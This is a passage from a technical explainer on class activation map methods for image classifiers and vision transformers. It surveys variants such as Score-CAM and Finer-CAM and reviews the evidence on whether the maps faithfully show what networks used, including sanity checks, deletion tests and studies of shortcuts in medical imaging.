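Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to cells with strong positive gradients, which helps when a picture contains several objects of the same class. LayerCAM is similar to HiResCAM but ignores negative gradients. Its main use is to draw maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and combine them with the map from the last layer.

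Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where that filter responded stay visible. It then runs the network on the masked image and weights the map by the class's score minus the score for a blank image. A ResNet-34 has 512 feature maps in its last layer, so it needs 512 extra runs. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also hides the region and measures how far the class's probability falls, because an important region should affect the result both when it is shown and when it is hidden.

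Ablation-CAM removes feature maps inside the network instead of masking the image, but its weights don't reduce to CAM's. In the dog and cat example, removing the first feature map lowers the dog score by 8, and removing the second raises it by 2. The weights are therefore in the ratio 4 to −1, whereas CAM's are 2 to −1. The drop in score already reflects how active a feature map is, so multiplying by the map counts its activity twice.

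Eigen-CAM uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in a data set. It is simple and needs no gradients, but it ignores the class, so it can't show why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

The extra computing time brings little benefit on networks that end in a single linear layer. Khadka and colleagues compared the methods using a combined score, which is higher for compact, stable maps whose highlighted region is enough to keep the network's confidence high. On these networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.80, Score-CAM 0.79 and Ablation-CAM 0.78. On three VGG networks, where a gradient only approximates a feature map's effect, Score-CAM did somewhat better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.77 against 0.74.

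Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Fusion-CAM*. They describe gradient-based maps as precise but noisy and incomplete, and mask-based maps as broad but too smooth. Their method removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map and merges it with a Score-CAM map. It then takes roughly the higher value where the merged map and the Score-CAM map agree, and roughly the average where they don't. They report better results on masking tests, but a cell in the combined map no longer corresponds to any single quantity in the network.

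### Weights that every class shares

Most of these methods explain one class's score, but softmax responds only to differences between scores. Take a CAM network and add the same amount $v_k$ to every class's weight on feature map $k$. Every class score then rises by the same total, $\Delta = \sum_k v_k F_k$, and the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+\Delta)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'}+\Delta)} = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'})} = P_c$$

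The maps do change. Each class's map gains $\sum_k v_k f_k(x,y)$, which varies from cell to cell.

In the earlier example, the weights on the second feature map were −1 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". Adding 3 to both makes them 2 and 6. The network still gives "dog" a probability of about 98%, but the bottom right cell of the dog map goes from −2 to 4, so a region that counted against "dog" now appears to support it.

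*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) pointed out that such shared weights have no effect after softmax, and suggested subtracting the average weight over all classes. Oh and Noh worked out the consequences for CAM. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, generalized the argument: adding any pattern at all to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the predictions unchanged. The difference between two classes' maps doesn't have this problem, because whatever they share cancels out. In a network without biases, these differences also determine the probability:

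$$P_c = \left(\sum_{c'} \exp\Big(-\sum_{x,y}\big[H_c(x,y)-H_{c'}(x,y)\big]\Big)\right)^{-1}$$

Despite this argument, an ordinary CAM still correctly breaks down the score that the network computed. Training also limits how large the shared part can become. On each image, the standard loss for softmax classifiers pushes the right class's weight on a feature map up and the other classes' weights down, by amounts that cancel exactly. Under plain gradient descent, the average weight over all classes therefore stays at its starting value, usually near zero. The problem is more serious when a training method penalizes certain maps, as Setpal and Liu's method does to stop networks from relying on backgrounds. A network could avoid a penalty on ordinary maps by adding the same pattern to all of them, so Setpal and Liu penalize differences between maps instead.

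Score-CAM avoids the problem if it takes its weights from probabilities, as *Poly-CAM* describes, instead of from raw scores. Oh and Noh avoid it by training a second set of outputs on the same features, with an independent yes-or-no decision for each class, and drawing the maps from those outputs. When CAM was given the correct class on ImageNet, this raised the share of accurate boxes from 60.8% to 62.7% for ResNet-50 and made almost no difference for VGG-16.

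Even when the average weight is zero, two similar classes can have a great deal in common. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two birds with blue bodies. Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map for both names, centred on the body, although the birds differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the two scores, which amounts to using the weights

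$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $d$ is the similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The map for the grosbeak then highlights the wings. The subtraction has to come before negative values are set to zero, because subtracting two finished maps gives a noisier result. By default, Finer-CAM compares the class with its three closest rivals and averages the results, with $\gamma = 0.6$. At that setting, 40% of any shared weight remains, and only $\gamma = 1$ removes it completely.

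On CUB-200, the share of the map's heat inside the bird's bounding box rose from 58.2% with Grad-CAM to 62.9% with Finer-CAM. Finer-CAM's map depends on the rival class it compares the bird with. For an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. With Finer-CAM, the focus moved to the wing when the rival was a Patagonian sierra finch, to the head when it was a canary, and to the back when it was a bananaquit.

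### Vision transformers and image-text models

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps in its last layers. A typical one cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with information from all the others. An additional class token gathers information from the patches, and the classifier uses only that token's final values.

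To make a map, researchers arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid. The first number of each token forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on. The tokens must come from before the last round of attention, because after it they can no longer influence the class token. The usual weighting rules then apply, but HiResCAM's guarantee does not.

Gradient-based weights work badly on vision transformers. When Khadka and colleagues tested two of them, Grad-CAM's combined score was 0.17, compared with 0.80 on the CNNs with a linear layer. Keeping only the region that Grad-CAM highlighted reduced the model's confidence by 79% on average. Averaging the gradients can't be the main cause, because LayerCAM doesn't average them and scored only 0.18. Score-CAM reached 0.81 but took about 100 times as long as Grad-CAM.

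DD-CAM, Khadka and colleagues' own method, borrows a technique that programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. It sets groups of patch tokens to zero and discards each group whose removal leaves the predicted class unchanged, until removing any one of the remaining patches would change it. The map shows only those patches, weighted by how much the score drops when each is removed. Keeping just the highlighted region lowered confidence by 8%, compared with 15% for Score-CAM, and DD-CAM took about half as long. Several different sets of patches may each be enough for the prediction, but DD-CAM reports only one, so a patch missing from its map may still have contributed to the score.

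Attention records how strongly each token draws on the others, but Eshghi and colleagues caution that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class. They describe methods that trace the score back through the attention layers instead of using attention directly as the map. Another method, Prompt-CAM, adds a learned token for each class to a pre-trained transformer and uses the attention between that token and the patches as the map.

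Models that connect images and text, such as CLIP, make it possible to map things that were never classes in training. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. The text's numbers replace the classifier's weights, so any phrase can serve as the class. When Zhang and colleagues used the phrase "red epaulets", meaning the red shoulder patches on some birds, Grad-CAM produced only a weak response. Subtracting the score for "bird" from the score for "red epaulets" produced a map that highlighted the patches.

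Score-CAM also works with CLIP but is slow. A variant called gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose the most promising feature maps and runs the masking test only on those. Eshghi and colleagues report that this makes it about eight times as fast, but warn that maps of this kind depend strongly on how the user words the prompt.

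## Do the maps show what the network used?

A map is faithful if it marks what influenced the network's output and nothing else. There is no independent record of what a network used, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly by hiding parts of the image, randomizing the network's weights, or adding a feature whose role they already know.

### The evidence from the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion by checking whether the patches that changed the class score most when hidden were also the hottest. Across 2,510 Pascal VOC photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM did better than CAM, but both figures are low. The gap between them is weak evidence about the value of gradients, because it must come from Grad-CAM's removal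 of negative values or from differences between the networks.

Occlusion is also an imperfect measure of what a network uses. If a network can recognize a dog from either its head or its tail, hiding one of them may barely change the score, even though the network normally uses both.

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with online workers. In one, 43 workers looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and said which kind each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation; guessing would give 50%.

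The other study measured trust in two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers rated which network seemed more reliable from the maps alone, on a scale from −2 to 2 where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps can help people trust the better network, although they tested only one pair of networks.

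The Grad-CAM paper's best-known example is a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses. The researchers trained a VGG-16 on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. The team then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90%.

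The retraining is stronger evidence than the map that the network used gender. Heat on a face suggests that something about the face mattered, but a face carries information about age and expression as well as gender, and the map can't show which of these the network used. Rebalancing the training pictures changed the suspected cause directly, and accuracy rose, as it should have if the team's explanation was right. That result would be evidence even if the map had been wrong. It isn't conclusive, because the new pictures may have differed from the old ones in other ways. The team could also have found the problem without a map by counting errors separately for men and women, since the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

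### Randomizing the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a saliency method should pass before anyone relies on it. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. Random weights retain nothing from training, so a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned.

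In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorize its training set (theirs got more than 95% of it right) but does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine lines from guided backpropagation, so it was likely to share the problem.

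Whether Grad-CAM passes depends somewhat on the measure of similarity. By the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps for an Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

These results weaken the trust study, because the workers judged Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM. VGG-16 also scored 1.00 with guided backpropagation, whose images barely depend on the learned weights. Much of the workers' preference may therefore have come from differences between the two networks' architectures rather than from what the networks had learned.

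Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the task and the data. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to mark, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of it. The similarity then comes from the picture rather than from a fault in the method.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso once it was trained. On such tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before, and plain pixel gradients passed too. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. They accept that a useful map must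 depend on the network, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

A faithful method must pass both tests, but an unfaithful one can pass them too. Suppose a program used the network's weights to generate a random position and drew a hot spot there. New weights would move the spot, so the program would pass, yet its maps would be worthless. The tests can therefore rule out methods that ignore the network, but not methods that respond to it and mark the wrong places.

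### A network cut off from part of the image

Testing whether the maps show what the network used requires a case where the right answer is known. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose output cannot depend on the bottom of the picture, then checked whether the maps marked anything there.

The researchers removed the final pooling step from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set to zero every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of cells. The top five rows remained connected, and their receptive fields reach well down into the image, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, were completely cut off. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design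 without the cut.

The team then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another of the same species, with the seam at the edge of the cut-off strip. For the second, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the results so that the lower animal lay mostly in the strip. Each image showed the animal in both parts, but only the upper part could affect the output.

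They scored each map by the share of its magnitude that fell in the strip. With $v$ for the value of the enlarged map at a pixel, the score is

$$\mu = 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{strip}} v^2}{\sum_{\text{image}} v^2}}$$

A faithful map would score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
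| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The score uses squared values, so Grad-CAM's 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's total squared heat was in the strip, not that 22.7% of its heat was. Grad-CAM favoured the part that the network could use, but it also marked an area that had no influence on the output. It gives each feature map a single weight, so a filter for fur that responds to both animals lights up the lower one as well. Eigen-CAM did worst, as expected, since it ignores everything after the feature maps, including the layer with the cut.

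Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, which receives no input from the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in the disconnected half. This is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than the experiment on the trained network, because with random weights, the weighted sum of the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive.

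HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient of every disconnected cell is zero. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, not just the bottom 24%, even though the area in between could influence the output through the receptive fields of the upper cells. Draelos and Carin argue that only a mathematical proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of network, but their own proof is about cells, not pixels.

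The experiment isn't evidence against CAM on the networks CAM was designed for. Taimeskhanov and colleagues could disconnect the bottom rows only because a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell. With global average pooling, all the cells of a feature map share one weight, so disconnecting the bottom rows this way would disconnect the top ones too.

### Deletion and insertion tests

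For most networks, there is no known right answer to check a map against, so researchers usually mask parts of the image instead. In a deletion test, they rank the patches of an image by their heat, replace them a few at a time starting with the hottest, and record the network's confidence in the class at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so a large area is better.

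The tester must choose what replaces a deleted patch. A black square adds edges and brightness values that may not have appeared in the training images, so confidence may fall because the picture is unlike those images. Testers also choose the size of the patches, whether to track confidence in the predicted class or the true one, and whether to score the whole curve or just its beginning.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three filled the patch with a fixed value (extreme black, extreme white, or the lowest intensity in the scan). The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations.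 The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, using the Grad-CAM map to choose which patches to delete was hardly better than choosing at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. The likely reason for the difference is that black patches disrupted the network wherever they were. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method that combines attention across layers with gradients, each ranked first in one of the two tests, but the differences between them are well within the margin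 of error.

The ranking also depended on the measure used. Under attention masking, the two leaders tied over the whole deletion curve, Gradient Attention Rollout led over the first 30% of it, and Grad-CAM led on insertion. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the ranking may not hold for other networks. In particular, it shouldn't be assumed to hold for CNNs, because HiResCAM has a guarantee there that it lacks on transformers.

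Related tests keep the hot regions of the image, dim the rest, and measure how much the network's confidence falls. A map that is hot everywhere scores very well because it leaves the image unchanged. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SL-CBM* that two common measures of this kind, average drop and average increase, don't detect Fake-CAM, a map designed to cheat such tests.

### Finding faults

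Many users care less about faithfulness than about whether a map would reveal a fault in the network. Researchers can test this by training the network on images with a planted shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in those images but has nothing to do with the object.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests this with a small marker in the corner of the picture. The network trained with the marker classified 98.0% of marked test images correctly but only 63.0% of clean ones, so it clearly depended on the marker. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the marker in 100% of the marked images and on the same, now empty, spot in 92% of the clean ones. The maps of the clean images may well be correct, since a missing marker is also informative, but a user who didn't know about the marker would see only that they highlighted an empty corner.

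Grad-CAM sometimes gives even less of a hint. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment, with a red patch planted in the training images of a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. In a test picture, the network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM mostly marked the sheep. The patch showed up only when the researchers traced the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

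A map that highlights a marker is also weak evidence that the network used it, unless the map doesn't highlight the marker when the network ignores it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

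The watermark was a clue to the class only for the first group of networks, and their accuracy fell when it stopped being informative. Yet five saliency methods highlighted it strongly for all three groups. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's heat, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues tested pixel-level methods, not CAM or Grad-CAM, so the figures don't transfer directly. But nobody ran the same control in the doctor and nurse case by checking whether the maps would also have highlighted faces for a network that ignored gender.

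Real faults are harder to find than planted ones. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the site, 47% to 64% of the findings it flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the team measured how strongly the Grad-CAM heat was concentrated in the chest, and tested whether this measure separated correct flags from false ones.

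The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means the measure is no better than chance. Confidence here is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for raising a flag.

| Test site | Heat in the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

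The maps helped distinguish correct flags from false alarms only in Hanoi, and even there they helped less than confidence did. Keeping the more confident half of the Hanoi flags reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat reduced it to 50.3%. Combining the two measures didn't help. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be false at a given level of confidence, whereas in Hanoi they were less likely to be false. An error detector tuned at the NIH therefore worked worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

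The Grad-CAM maps in this study had passed the weight randomization test. On DenseNet-121, they are also CAMs without the negative values, so they correctly show where the score came from. As Chapagai and colleagues explain, a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag, so an accurate map of a mistaken calculation can look reasonable. However, the study reduced each map to one number, and a radiologist might notice things it doesn't capture. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the experts' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists had marked.

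There is less evidence on how people perform when they see the maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the experiment measured overall accuracy rather than how well the surgeons detected faults. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study that comes closer to testing for a known flaw. In that study, clinicians worked with a systematically biased model, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm the model did.
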